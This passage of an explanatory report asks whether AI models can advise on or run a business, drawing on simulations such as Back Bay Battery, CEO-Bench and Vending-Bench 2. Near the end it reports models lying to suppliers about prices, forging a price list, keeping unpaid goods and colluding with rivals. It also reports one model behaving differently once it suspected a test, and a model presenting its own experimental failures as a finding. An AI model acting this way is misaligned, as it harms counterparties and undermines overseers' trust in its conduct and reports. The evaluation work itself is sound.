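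Most of that gain probably came from imitating a stronger model, whatever the subject. When the small model imitated the same teacher on ordinary reasoning problems instead of games, it reached 60.8%, so the games added less than two points at that stage. The tests covered mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning, but not business decisions. *Stratagem* (2026) also points out that the final result of a game doesn't show whether a model used reasoning that would be useful elsewhere or tricks that work only in that game.

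Bansal and colleagues simulated a wholesaler, a task much closer to strategy. A model buys fresh produce for 90 simulated days, and some consequences are delayed. For example, a restaurant that receives a short delivery orders less in the following weeks. The researchers used four simulated businesses for training and a fifth for tuning, and held back a sixth until the end.

They first tried imitation, training one model on 65,235 recorded actions from 44 highly profitable runs and then having it take over 24 partly finished quarters. It broke down in 17 of them and never beat the original run. A plausible reason is that the records, like many business histories, contained the actions but not the private reasoning behind them.

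Another approach worked better. The researchers restored the simulation to a morning between day 60 and day 85 and had a model, Qwen3.8-27B, play on from there four times. The model earned a reward each time it finished with more profit than the original run had made from that morning on. Everything before that morning was identical, so the comparison isolated the effect of the later decisions. Rewarding the amount of profit instead worked badly, because a crashed run counted as a loss of 65,000 dollars. Runs that finished looked excellent by comparison, even when they had earned thousands of dollars less than the original.

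On the sealed business, training mainly made the model more consistent. It dropped its protection against short deliveries 1.0 times per quarter, down from 5.8, and quarters with losses above 10,000 dollars fell from three in twelve to one. Its reasoning already recognised that empty shelves hide demand about 85% of the time, and training hardly improved this. So part of the model's problem was inconsistency rather than a lack of knowledge. Nine leading models show a similar gap. Across 323 quarters in which short deliveries drove customers away, they noted the connection in 69, and in only 12 of those did they also protect every customer within three days.

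The effect on profit is uncertain. The trained model did 1,489 dollars better per quarter than the untrained one, with a standard error of 1,133, so chance could easily explain the difference. The trained model still lost 4,495 dollars per quarter on average, while GPT-6 Astra made 1,969. Confirming a true gain of 1,489 dollars would take about 55 quarters per version, by the same reasoning that gave 1,560 outcomes. That is nearly fourteen years of trading for a real firm, but a simulator can run those quarters far faster.

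One of the trained model's habits did not carry over to the new business. In the fifth business, when its cheapest supplier became unreliable, the model moved orders to another that also delivered in a day. In the sixth, the reliable suppliers took two days, so using them would have required holding more stock. The model instead gave the failing supplier an even larger share of its orders and relied on emergency purchases. The two businesses followed the same rules and differed only in details such as delivery times, so moving from a simulated wholesaler to a real software firm would be a far bigger test.

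Simulators also contain only the consequences that their designers thought of. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) replaces hand-built simulators with a language model that simulates the environment and grades the result. This could supply endless practice at little expense, and it has worked for customer-service tasks. For strategy, the method risks being circular, because a simulated rival would behave according to what the model learned from the same flawed record.

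### What do developers actually train on?

Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much strategic material their models train on. Ord had to estimate the length of training attempts because companies don't usually publish it. Mantic says only that "to our knowledge" the leading models have had no explicit training in forecasting. But the companies buy a lot of expert work, and some of it may already cover strategy. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write examples and grading criteria, and the firms that supply such data earn billions a year.

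Inferring a model's training from its mistakes is risky. In *LLMs are terrible at designing AI systems*, Goedecke (2026) discusses a user who asked Claude for a tool to spot contradictions between stored notes. A language model can do this by reading the notes, but Claude spent weeks on an elaborate system of formal logic that could not have worked. Goedecke considers two explanations based on training. Most of the code in Claude's training data may predate language models, and its practice tasks may have given it no access to one, though he says he does not know the second "for a fact". He prefers a third explanation, that models are not very good at software design.

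The same competing explanations apply to weak strategic advice. For example, the fall in scores between generations of models on the Back Bay Battery simulation could reflect a shift in training towards code, or a change in how the newer models handle instructions or risk. A developer could separate these explanations by training two models that differ only in whether they received graded strategic practice, then comparing their advice to firms that neither had seen. The experiment on the simulated wholesaler is a small version of that test.

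## Do gains in coding and science carry over to strategy?

If skill at coding and science carries over to strategy, the shortage of strategic training data matters much less, since each new model should advise the pharmacy owner better than the one before. Allen and McDonald tested this by running several generations of models through Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach strategy and innovation, and comparing the results with the models' scores on other tests. The models improved until early 2025, and then several of the strongest did worse.

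### How the simulation works

The player manages a battery maker for eight years. At the start, about 80% of its revenue comes from an established type of battery and 20% from supercapacitors, a newer way of storing energy that suits few customers so far. Each year, the player sets a price and a sales forecast for both products and divides a small research budget among five possible improvements to each. The pharmacy firm faces a similar choice between its shrinking old market and the hospital contract.

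Around the fourth year, foreign competitors push down the price of the old batteries, and even good management can only limit the damage. Supercapacitors need several years of concentrated research before many customers want them, and a single year's spending almost never pays off. Once the research crosses a technical threshold, sales can grow very quickly. Players usually do best by making the old battery cheaper to produce while investing modestly in supercapacitors from early on. A player who commits to supercapacitors too soon runs out of the profits that pay for the research.

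In the version that students play, the research budget can't exceed 3% of forecast revenue, so a forecast of $200 million allows $6 million of research. A higher forecast allows more research but is harder to meet, and managers lose their jobs if sales fall 50% short of the forecast in any one year or stay more than 20% short for over three years. They also lose their jobs if they make a loss three years running.

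Allen and McDonald connected 21 proprietary models and 13 that anyone can download to the simulation. For each simulated year, their program gave the model sales figures, customer preferences and market news, and the model returned 14 numbers and an explanation. Teaching materials for the case are public, so the researchers disguised it, calling the company "EnergyCo" and the supercapacitor the "Quantum Storage Cell". When they asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, four gave detailed answers that matched the teaching materials, but none could give useful advice about EnergyCo.

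That check is not conclusive, because a model given a full year of the firm's data might still recognise the plot. But recognising it should raise a model's score, so it probably doesn't explain why newer models do worse.

### Scores rose and then fell

Allen and McDonald compared the models with the first complete runs of 249 MBA students at a leading American business school. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse than the average student. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four beat the student average.

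GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below it. They earned high profits from the old batteries but had low total revenue and very little revenue from supercapacitors. In one run, GPT-5 explained its decision as "Pause all QSC R&D due to long lead times", where QSC stands for the disguised supercapacitor. But long lead times are a reason to start early if the firm will need the product later.

The researchers then compared these results with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. From GPT-3.5 to o4-mini, models that did better on the science questions also did better in the simulation. From o3-mini to GPT-5, models with higher science scores did worse in the simulation. The link between users' ratings of chat answers and simulation results also flattened or reversed. Allen and McDonald suggest that tuning models for coding, chat and science may make them worse at handling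 uncertainty.

The rise in this pattern is good evidence that general ability carries over to some extent. The models improved greatly over two or three years, even though the researchers gave them no examples or special training for the simulation.

The falling part of the trend is weaker evidence because it covers only a few models. It also starts with o3-mini, the top scorer, so later scores were likely to be lower whatever the cause. The dates don't fit the simple explanation that newer training displaces strategic skill. The versions of o3 and o4-mini that Allen and McDonald tested both date from 16 April 2025, yet o3 did badly and o4-mini came second. Claude Sonnet 4, which did well, is a month newer than both. The successful models were mostly lighter, so a model's size or way of reasoning may matter as much as its training date.

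### What the score rewards

The ranking depends on a composite score that combines three outcomes. $P$ is total profit over the eight years, and $N$ is revenue from the new technology in the final year. $R$ is all the other revenue, which leaves out $N$ to avoid counting it twice. Each outcome is scaled so that the worst run in the data gets 0 and the best gets 1, and the score is the average:

$$S=\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{P-P_{\min}}{P_{\max}-P_{\min}}+\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}+\frac{N-N_{\min}}{N_{\max}-N_{\min}}\right)$$

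The equal weights are a choice, and different weights can change which run wins. The table shows two invented runs, one that protects the old business and one that balances the two. The last column weights profit at 70% and each of the other outcomes at 15%.

| Run | Profit | Revenue | New-technology sales | Equal weights | 70% on profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects the old business | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
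| Balances the two | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The balanced run wins under equal weights and loses when profit gets 70% of the weight. The order changes at about 56%. A pharmacy-software owner who plans to close the firm and retire in eight years might reasonably care that much about profit, while one who hopes to sell the firm would care more about growth.

Weighting the three outcomes equally also favours growth more than it seems to, because two of them measure growth. Among the models, final-year supercapacitor revenue had a correlation of 0.76 with total revenue but only 0.20 with profit.

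Because of the scaling, a new run can change the scores of earlier ones. If the worst run has no supercapacitor sales and a new model doubles the previous record, every other run's score on that outcome is halved. The gap between the two invented runs then shrinks from 0.15 to about 0.08, although neither firm has changed. Allen and McDonald warn against comparing composite scores from different sets of runs, and recommend reading the composite score alongside the separate outcomes.

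Those separate outcomes are the more reliable finding because they don't depend on how each one is weighted. GPT-5 and similar models made good profits but neglected the new technology. Whether that makes them bad strategists depends on what the owner wants.

### What changed when the researchers changed the rules

Dismissal could have distorted the results, because a model dismissed in year five has fewer years to earn revenue, and the stronger models did tend to be dismissed earlier. Allen and McDonald therefore repeated the test in a basic mode without dismissals. GPT-5 and o3 still had high profits and low supercapacitor revenue, and lighter models from late 2024 and early 2025 were still mostly ahead.

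There were two exceptions. GPT-5.2, one of the newest models in the study, came first, and o3-mini, the winner under the normal rules, did noticeably worse. o3-mini had often succeeded by pricing cautiously, which kept it from being dismissed, and had invested very little in supercapacitors. Its winning score therefore didn't come from unusual foresight about the new technology.

The researchers also tested whether the stronger models had misunderstood the goal. In the original prompt, they asked for decisions for "the upcoming year" without saying what to maximise, so maximising profit was a sensible interpretation. In a second prompt, they told the models to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing markets profitable.

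With a clearer prompt, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly and still scored below what the lighter models had achieved with the vague prompt, so misunderstanding the goal can't fully explain their results. But o3-mini and similar models overspent on supercapacitors, made losses and lost their jobs much sooner than they had with the vague prompt. Newer models generally did better than older ones with the clearer prompt, mainly because the older ones had got worse.

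The supposed decline in strategic skill therefore depends partly on the rules and the wording of the instructions. Allen and McDonald describe the newer models as more rigid and literal, and the older ones as flexible when instructions were vague but prone to going too far when they were specific. An owner who gives a model a narrow goal has reason to worry about either tendency.

The open models' results add little support for a general decline. These models mostly scored well below the proprietary ones, and their scores seem to have levelled off without clearly falling.

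### A single game with a known lesson

The students had an advantage over the models. Their course covered exploration, exploitation and disruption (the process by which a new technology displaces an established one), so they probably expected the new technology to matter. But they played outside class, spent only an hour or two on it and earned no grade for doing well. Allen and McDonald also can't rule out that some students from 2023 onwards used ChatGPT against instructions. They treat the student average as background to the comparison between models, and a small difference from it may not mean much.

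A more basic problem is that the simulation was built to teach a lesson. One of its designers was Clayton Christensen, the Harvard scholar known for the theory of disruptive innovation. Patient investment in the new technology can earn large returns in the game, but in real markets many promising technologies never become profitable.

Suppose research costs $5 million a year for four years and then has a chance $s$ of bringing in $60 million. The investment is worth

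$$60s-20$$

million dollars on average, which is positive only if $s$ is above one third. A model that refuses to invest looks foolish in a game where the technology works, but it would be right in any market where such bets succeed less than a third of the time. One game with one fixed set of rules can't show whether a model can tell the two kinds of market apart. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) makes a related objection, that simulations test performance against known payoffs and not foresight about a future that is really uncertain.

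The study also covers no models from 2026. Its newest models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, were tested in December 2025. The project's public page, *BBB Benchmark*, describes steady improvement followed by a recent decline. It also links to the code, so researchers with access to the simulation could rerun it on current models. Newer models have made gains in other simulated businesses, so the decline may not have continued.

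### Why advice and action may differ

In the trendslop experiment, ChatGPT tended to favour exploration when researchers only asked it to choose. In Back Bay Battery, GPT-5 had a budget to divide and put most of it into the old business. An owner who asked ChatGPT for a general opinion could have got the opposite of what GPT-5, made by the same company, would do with the firm's budget. Part of this difference may come from the wording, since the two studies used different prompts, but there are also good reasons to expect a difference.

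A model can choose the word "exploration" in answer to a general question without reducing anyone's profit. In the simulation, every dollar spent on supercapacitors visibly reduces this year's profit, and according to the customer data, few people want the product yet. A general question contains no such figures, so fashionable management writing has more influence on the answer. The model's behaviour in the game is better in that respect because it responds to the facts of the case, though it may give too much weight to facts about the present.

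Deciding year by year makes this worse. In the earlier example, suppose the technology is certain to work after four years of research. The whole plan costs $20 million and brings in $60 million, so it is worth $40 million. But one year of research on its own costs $5 million and brings in nothing. If the model evaluates each year's spending separately, it will reject the research every time, and the firm will end up with nothing to replace its old product. The prompt's request for decisions for the upcoming year may have encouraged this approach.

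A researcher could test the explanation by asking a model for a complete eight-year plan at the start and then letting it decide year by year. If the plan includes steady research and the yearly decisions don't, the model can plan the right strategy but doesn't follow it. The leading models that ran the simulated wholesaler had a similar weakness, since they usually failed to protect customers even when they had identified the harm from short deliveries. If the plan leaves out the research too, the problem is the model's judgement of the technology.

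People also praise innovation and then spend the budget on existing products, which is why business schools teach the subject with a simulation. The pharmacy owner can easily check whether a model does the same by asking it to assign all the engineers to particular work in each of the next eight quarters, rather than asking whether the firm should innovate. If its general advice was to invest in the hospital product but its schedule never gives that product more than one engineer, the plan contradicts the advice. Allen and McDonald also suggest comparing the answers of several models, since any one may have a hidden weakness.

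### Epoch AI's test on its own work

More recently, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported in November that none of the models met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which describes an earlier round, defines these percentages as the share of a human employee's grading criteria that the work satisfied. Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. A report that satisfies 65% of the criteria still needs revision, and someone has to find its faults first.

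A model can also have a high average and still fail every task. Suppose each task has 20 criteria, and the model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all 20 is

$$0.82^{20}\approx 0.02$$

If a model has a 97% chance of meeting each of 20 independent criteria, it has about a 54% chance of meeting them all. Real criteria aren't independent, but the example shows why complete successes may be very rare until a model's success rate on each criterion is close to 100%, and then quickly become common.

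Epoch's choice of tasks also makes the result look somewhat worse. Before publishing the October results, the group removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, only tasks that models fail will remain.

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65% in October. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in less than a month while OpenAI's gained none. Yet Mowshowitz (2026) also notes in *AI #195* that the two newer models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. Models with similar scores on standard tests can evidently differ a lot in how well they do a particular organisation's work.

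A single number hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. In the previous generation, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software, where Fable 5.1 scored 167, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. If the index varies this much between two fields where answers can be checked, it can hardly predict performance on work that resembles neither.

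Other tests of professional work rank the models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including finance, law and chip design, but reports that it is weak at software engineering. None of the fields is business strategy, so the pharmacy owner can't choose an adviser from these rankings and would learn more by testing a few models on one of the firm's past decisions.

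### Weaknesses in research judgement

Research requires some of the same judgement as strategy, although Epoch's tasks are not strategic decisions. A researcher has to decide which idea deserves several months of work before anyone knows whether it will succeed. The October round found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. They could suggest promising directions but had more trouble turning them into feasible experiments.

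GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This kind of mistake would be particularly expensive in business. The pharmacy firm, for example, could test demand for a new product with a broken order form and conclude that nobody wants it.

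In the November round, Hong found several weaknesses in the models' work on research tasks. The models reused existing ideas and tended to keep their first attempt, where a good researcher would try a second approach and compare the two. They also struggled to pick out the most important findings, which a strategic report needs to do too. If a report gives twenty risks equal space, it may mention the hospital group's habit of hiring its suppliers' staff without making clear that this risk could put the firm out of business.

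The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This weakens the common safeguard of asking a model to choose the better of its own plan and someone else's. If a model reviews its plan by the same mistaken standards it used to write it, the plan will look good to it, and removing names from the plans won't help much. A model from another company might have different standards, although models with similar training may share some of them.

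Scientists have a milder form of this bias. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that models had developed from the scientists' own papers. They rated ideas higher when these resembled their own, and valued an idea's chance of being true more than its novelty. Leading models' ratings agreed only weakly with the scientists'. The models' ideas were weakest in fields where several theories compete and interpretation depends on context, which also describes business strategy quite well.

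No model in the study spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, the idea that something has no effect. Human scientists proposed them more freely. In a firm, the equivalent would be suggesting that a planned reorganisation will change nothing, which is sometimes the most useful advice.

### Can models choose the right problem?

Models now carry out research much better than they choose what to research. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Similarly, a model could give the pharmacy owner a very good plan for winning a contract that the firm shouldn't want.

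Models can struggle to find new ideas even when they can test them reliably. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a new way of training AI models and compared the results with a method from a human paper that the agents had never seen. Software could measure exactly how well each method worked, and the agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains. This is one comparison with one paper, and models have produced original proofs in mathematics, but the result suggests that slow feedback is not the only thing that makes new ideas hard to find.

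In a larger study with similar findings, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), 936 agents wrote studies and reviewed one another's work for twelve weeks. The agents checked results reliably when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas. About a third of those in the first laboratory openly corrected their own claims before publishing. The preference for their own output that Epoch observed may therefore be weaker when a model can run a test that could prove it wrong.

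However, some evidence suggests that models may also be improving quickly at strategy. Hall and Myers mention analyses in which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. Models have also improved at Slay the Spire, a strategy video game in which early choices affect the player's strength much later. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The game has fixed rules and a clear winner, but the improvement shows that models can very quickly get better at making long sequences of decisions.

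The most direct counter-evidence concerns real businesses. University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* found that models were better than people at predicting which of 30 live crowdfunding projects would succeed. All the projects launched after the models' training data ended. The models made 870 pairwise comparisons, enough to judge every pair in both orders and so allow for the effect of which option comes first.

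This is a real test of business judgement, because the models could not have memorised the answers and no designer had built in a lesson for them to rediscover. But the models chose among plans that other people had written. Crowdfunding campaigns also usually end within weeks, whereas the battery maker's manager has to keep funding a plan for years while it appears to be failing.

It may also be possible to train better judgement directly. Evans's team trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on the scientists' ratings. It then predicted expert opinion up to 27% better than the leading general models, and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. The stronger models' skill in coding and mathematics had not given them this sense of what experts value, but a weaker model learned much of it from a few thousand people's judgements. Ratings are quick to collect, however, and they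 record what scientists think of an idea before anyone has tested it.

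## Can models run a business over a long period?

A simulated company lets a model make hundreds of connected decisions and see their effect on its bank balance without anyone waiting years. In June 2026, researchers at Princeton University released CEO-Bench, in which a model runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the score is the cash it holds at the end. If the balance falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

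Each model had three runs. In the latest results, only three models finished their best run with more money than they started with. Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 $2.4 million. A fixed rule that used no AI reached $15.8 million.

### How the simulated company works

The model manages the company by writing code and has 34 tools and a database of 19 tables, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*. It sets prices, divides advertising between channels and customer groups, pays for product development and support, and negotiates with large customers. It can also read a simulated social network for complaints and news of competitors.

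The customers belong to 26 groups. Each customer has a budget and a minimum standard of quality, which rises with the price, and the model can't see either. If $Q_t$ is the quality a customer experiences on day $t$ and $Q^{\text{req}}_t$ is the quality they expect at that price, their satisfaction is

$$S_t=\lambda S_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)\,(Q_t-Q^{\text{req}}_t)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly past experience counts. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the model saves money on servers, so that quality drops by 10 points. Satisfaction falls by only 1 point on the first day and by 6.5 points after ten days. Customers then decide whether to leave when their next monthly bill arrives. A manager who checked the sales figures after a week could easily conclude that the saving had done no harm.

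Investments, by contrast, look bad at first, because advertising and research cost money at once and bring in revenue weeks later, if at all. Meanwhile the market keeps changing. Competitors raise customers' expectations, partly by copying the company's improvements, and economic figures arrive late.

The pharmacy owner would recognise most of this. But CEO-Bench reduces the product to a single quality score, because the researchers found no reliable way to evaluate a new kind of product. It therefore tests how well a model runs a business that someone else has chosen, and leaves out decisions like the hospital contract, which would change what the firm makes.

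### Why a simple rule beat every model

The winning rule is very simple. The business sets its prices once and keeps them fixed. It picks one group of customers and spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for them and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to them. It adjusts server capacity to recent use and stops optional spending if cash falls to $100,000. It does no market research and ignores large customers.

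The rule also had advantages that the models lacked. The researchers ran 24 versions of it for the full 500 days each, a total of 12,000 simulated days, and kept the best. These runs used the same random seed that the models faced, but no model could replay the 500 days with different settings after seeing how they turned out. The rule took the best advertising channel for its customers from the simulator's own table, whereas the models had to infer it from sales.

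Trying many versions would help even if none of them contained any insight. Suppose a reasonable plan has a 10% chance of ending above $15 million. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent plans gets there is

$$1-0.9^{n}$$

which is 27% for three attempts and 92% for 24. The 24 versions were not independent, since they shared most of their features, but the advantage is real.

The rule's score shows that a manager could make plenty of money in the simulated market simply by choosing one suitable group of customers and continuing to invest in it. Most models failed to do this. The result doesn't show that a business should replace its AI adviser with a rule, because an owner in a real market has no simulator in which to search for the right one. Fable 5 got 80% of the way to the rule's score without such a search, which is fairly impressive.

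The researchers also estimate that a company could in theory finish with about $2.2 billion. They assume nearly perfect knowledge of the market and very few lost customers, so the figure is a poor guide to what a good human manager would achieve.

### How much can three runs tell us?

The model scores are unstable. In the earlier results that The Decoder reported, Fable 5 reached $47.15 million, Opus 4.8 $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 $21.3 million, all well above the rule's score. In the later results, the rule's score is the same, but Opus 4.8's best run made less than a tenth of its earlier figure. Whatever the reason, it would be unwise to rely on the exact figures or on small differences between models.

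Fable 5 refused to continue one of the earlier runs. In the other two, some of its requests went to Opus 4.8, so the results attributed to Fable 5 partly reflect Opus 4.8's performance.

Reporting the best of three runs also hides failures. GPT-5.5 made its $21.3 million in one run and went bankrupt in the other two. Claude Opus 4.7 never went bankrupt, but its best run ended with only $390,000. If a bankruptcy counts as zero, GPT-5.5 averaged $7.1 million. But the pharmacy owner gets only one run, and might reasonably prefer Opus 4.7.

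### What the better runs had in common

In the earlier results, the researchers compared the strongest models with the rest on four measures, one of which was forecasting. Each simulated week, a model had to predict the company's cash four weeks ahead. Over the first month, Opus 4.8 had the smallest average error, and stronger models generally predicted better than weaker ones.

A model that can't predict next month's cash probably can't work out how its own decisions affect the business. The pharmacy owner could use the same check, which gives a result in four weeks rather than three years. But the check isn't sufficient on its own, because cash is also very easy to predict at a company that spends nothing and sells nothing.

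The stronger models also put more of their advertising into the channel that worked best for each group. There were five channels, so a model choosing at random would have put about 20% of its spending into the best one. Most models put in less. They had access to the sales history they needed in the database, but either did not analyse it or did not act on it.

The other two measures are cruder. The researchers judged how quickly a model noticed competitors by when the word "competitor" first appeared in its files, and how much it planned by how often it used the word "if". Stronger models did better on both, but a model could use "if" often without planning well. Too few models succeeded for these comparisons to do more than suggest causes.

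Willingness to keep investing may matter more than any of the four. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 tried new strategies as conditions changed, while Opus 4.7 mostly reacted to setbacks by cutting costs. In the later results, Fable 5's best run fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30 because it was paying for customers and product development. A cautious manager might have stopped investing at that point. GPT-5 made that kind of mistake in Back Bay Battery when it paused research because the benefits were too far away.

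Memory also affects the results. At the start of each simulated week, the researchers' harness erased the record of a model's actions and left it only its instructions and a file of its own notes. By week 40, a model had no record of week 3 except what it had written down. If a hospital kept adding unpaid work to its contract with the pharmacy-software firm and the model didn't note this in March, the model might renew the contract in December. Better note-taking could prevent such a mistake without any improvement in the model's judgement.

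### Is the length of the task the main difficulty?

The researchers cut the simulation from 500 days to 50 and told the models to maximise cash over that period. Only GPT-5.5 finished above its starting balance in the earlier results, and no model they tested did so in the latest ones. They concluded that most models are weak at coordinating decisions even towards a short-term goal.

That conclusion may be too strong, because 50 days is hardly long enough to recover an investment. Suppose winning a customer costs $60, and the customer then pays $25 a month for a year, so the company gains $240. If the customer joins on day 10, they pay on that day and again on day 40, so the company is still down $10 when the test ends. With those numbers, the best 50-day plan is to win no customers, and the company would still finish slightly below $1 million after paying for its servers.

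Fable 5's best long run would also have looked like a failure if the test had stopped on day 30. But GPT-5.5's earlier success suggests that a profit within 50 days was possible, at least in that version of the test. The models also knew when the test would end and could have limited their losses. It would be fairer to compare their 50-day results with those of a rule tuned for 50 days, though that rule might make very little money.

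In another experiment, the models did better against a weaker competitor, and the task became much easier without one. This is clearer evidence that much of the difficulty comes from the market changing over the 500 days, so that a plan which works in month two may stop working in month six.

The choice of harness also affects performance. When the researchers ran several models through popular coding assistants instead of their own minimal software, with Claude models in Claude Code and GPT models in Codex, the models took fewer actions and made less money. The researchers suspect the cause is the tools' built-in instructions, which are written for software development. Managing a company is ongoing work, whereas a programmer can stop once the program works.

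This fits the view that habits suited to coding are bad for running a business. But both cases used the same underlying model, so the experiment is better evidence about the effects of the software and its instructions than about the effects of training. An owner who asks a coding assistant to run the firm's finances may be getting worse results than the same model could produce in other software.

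### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench 2* is a simpler simulation from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. A model gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers on the internet, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, trusted wholesalers close down, and customers demand refunds. A run involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

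The table shows each model's average final balance over several runs. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, which reported the standings in mid-November. The rest come from Andon Labs' leaderboard and its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Final balance | Multiple of the $500 start |
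|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 33 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 times |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 19 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 19 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 11 times |

All of these models made a healthy profit, so current models can keep a small business going for a simulated year. They may still be far from the best possible result. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, nearly four times the top model's balance. That figure does not come from a person taking the test.

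Andon Labs fits a straight line through the successive record scores and finds that they rise by $822 a month. At that rate, models would take nearly five more years to reach $63,000. But there is no particular reason to expect scores to rise in a straight line, and because the line uses only record scores, it leaves out any new model that does worse than the one it replaces.

Claude Opus 5.5 made about $1,950 less than Opus 5. This is weak evidence of the kind of decline that Allen and McDonald found in their battery simulation, because the difference is smaller than the leaderboard's margin of plus or minus $2,094 for Opus 5's average. Newer models are mostly getting better at this task. Over the same period, GPT-6 Sol made about 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Fable 5.2 made 78% more than Fable 5.1.

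The vending machine is also an easier test of strategy than the software company. A model can see the effect of a bad price in the next few days' sales, and once it has found good suppliers, it can make money by repeating what works. Andon Labs finds that the top models keep using their tools steadily all year and buy at good prices. These habits are useful but mostly require persistence and bargaining. Fable 5 did best in CEO-Bench but performed disappointingly here, so a high score in one simulated business is a poor guide to performance in another.

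### Profits from lying to suppliers

Models make some of their money in Vending-Bench 2 through deception. In one run that Andon Labs describes, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the invented price, and the model's costs fell by about a quarter. In another run, Opus 5.5 reduced the prices it had really paid by about 21% and presented the results as its old distributor's price list.

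Models also misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model at the time or its reasoning shows it made the number up. By that standard, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 lied as well. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods it had never paid for.

Another language model plays the suppliers here, and it may be unusually easy to fool, although real suppliers also sometimes fall for people's bluffs. CEO-Bench doesn't use AI-played characters as referees because, according to The Decoder, the Princeton researchers were concerned that a simulated supplier can reward an agent for promises that no real supplier would believe.

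The time limit makes dishonesty even more attractive. The score is the bank balance on the last day, so a supplier who discovers a lie after that can't affect it. The pharmacy owner sells to a small, shrinking group of customers who probably talk to each other, and a reputation for inventing quotes could lose the owner far more money than the quotes saved. A model's score therefore overstates its value as a manager if some of its profit depends on gullible suppliers and a run that ends after 365 days.

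Lying isn't necessary for a high score, however. GPT-6 Astra came second in the table, and Andon Labs never found it lying.

### What if the model knows it is a test?

For much of its simulated year, Claude Fable 5.2 considered whether it was being tested. 新智元, relaying a post by Andon Labs, reports that the model recognised the benchmark and recalled details from the benchmark's paper, such as each product's fixed sensitivity to price. It interpreted a supplier's closure as a possible set-up and a customer's complaint as part of the test. This was partly right, since the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers, sudden closures and demands for refunds.

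The model traded timidly. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and paid about 40% more for goods than it needed to. It also had trouble remembering things, and Andon Labs thought its caution explained only part of the poor result.

Awareness of a test can also make a model bolder. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a June post by Andon Labs about an earlier model, quotes Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. Fable 5 also lied and colluded with rivals, although it refused to commit insurance fraud. Both models came from the same company and suspected that their world was artificial, but Fable 5 became careless about harming people in it, while the later model became wary of traps. A fixed adjustment to scores therefore can't correct for test awareness.

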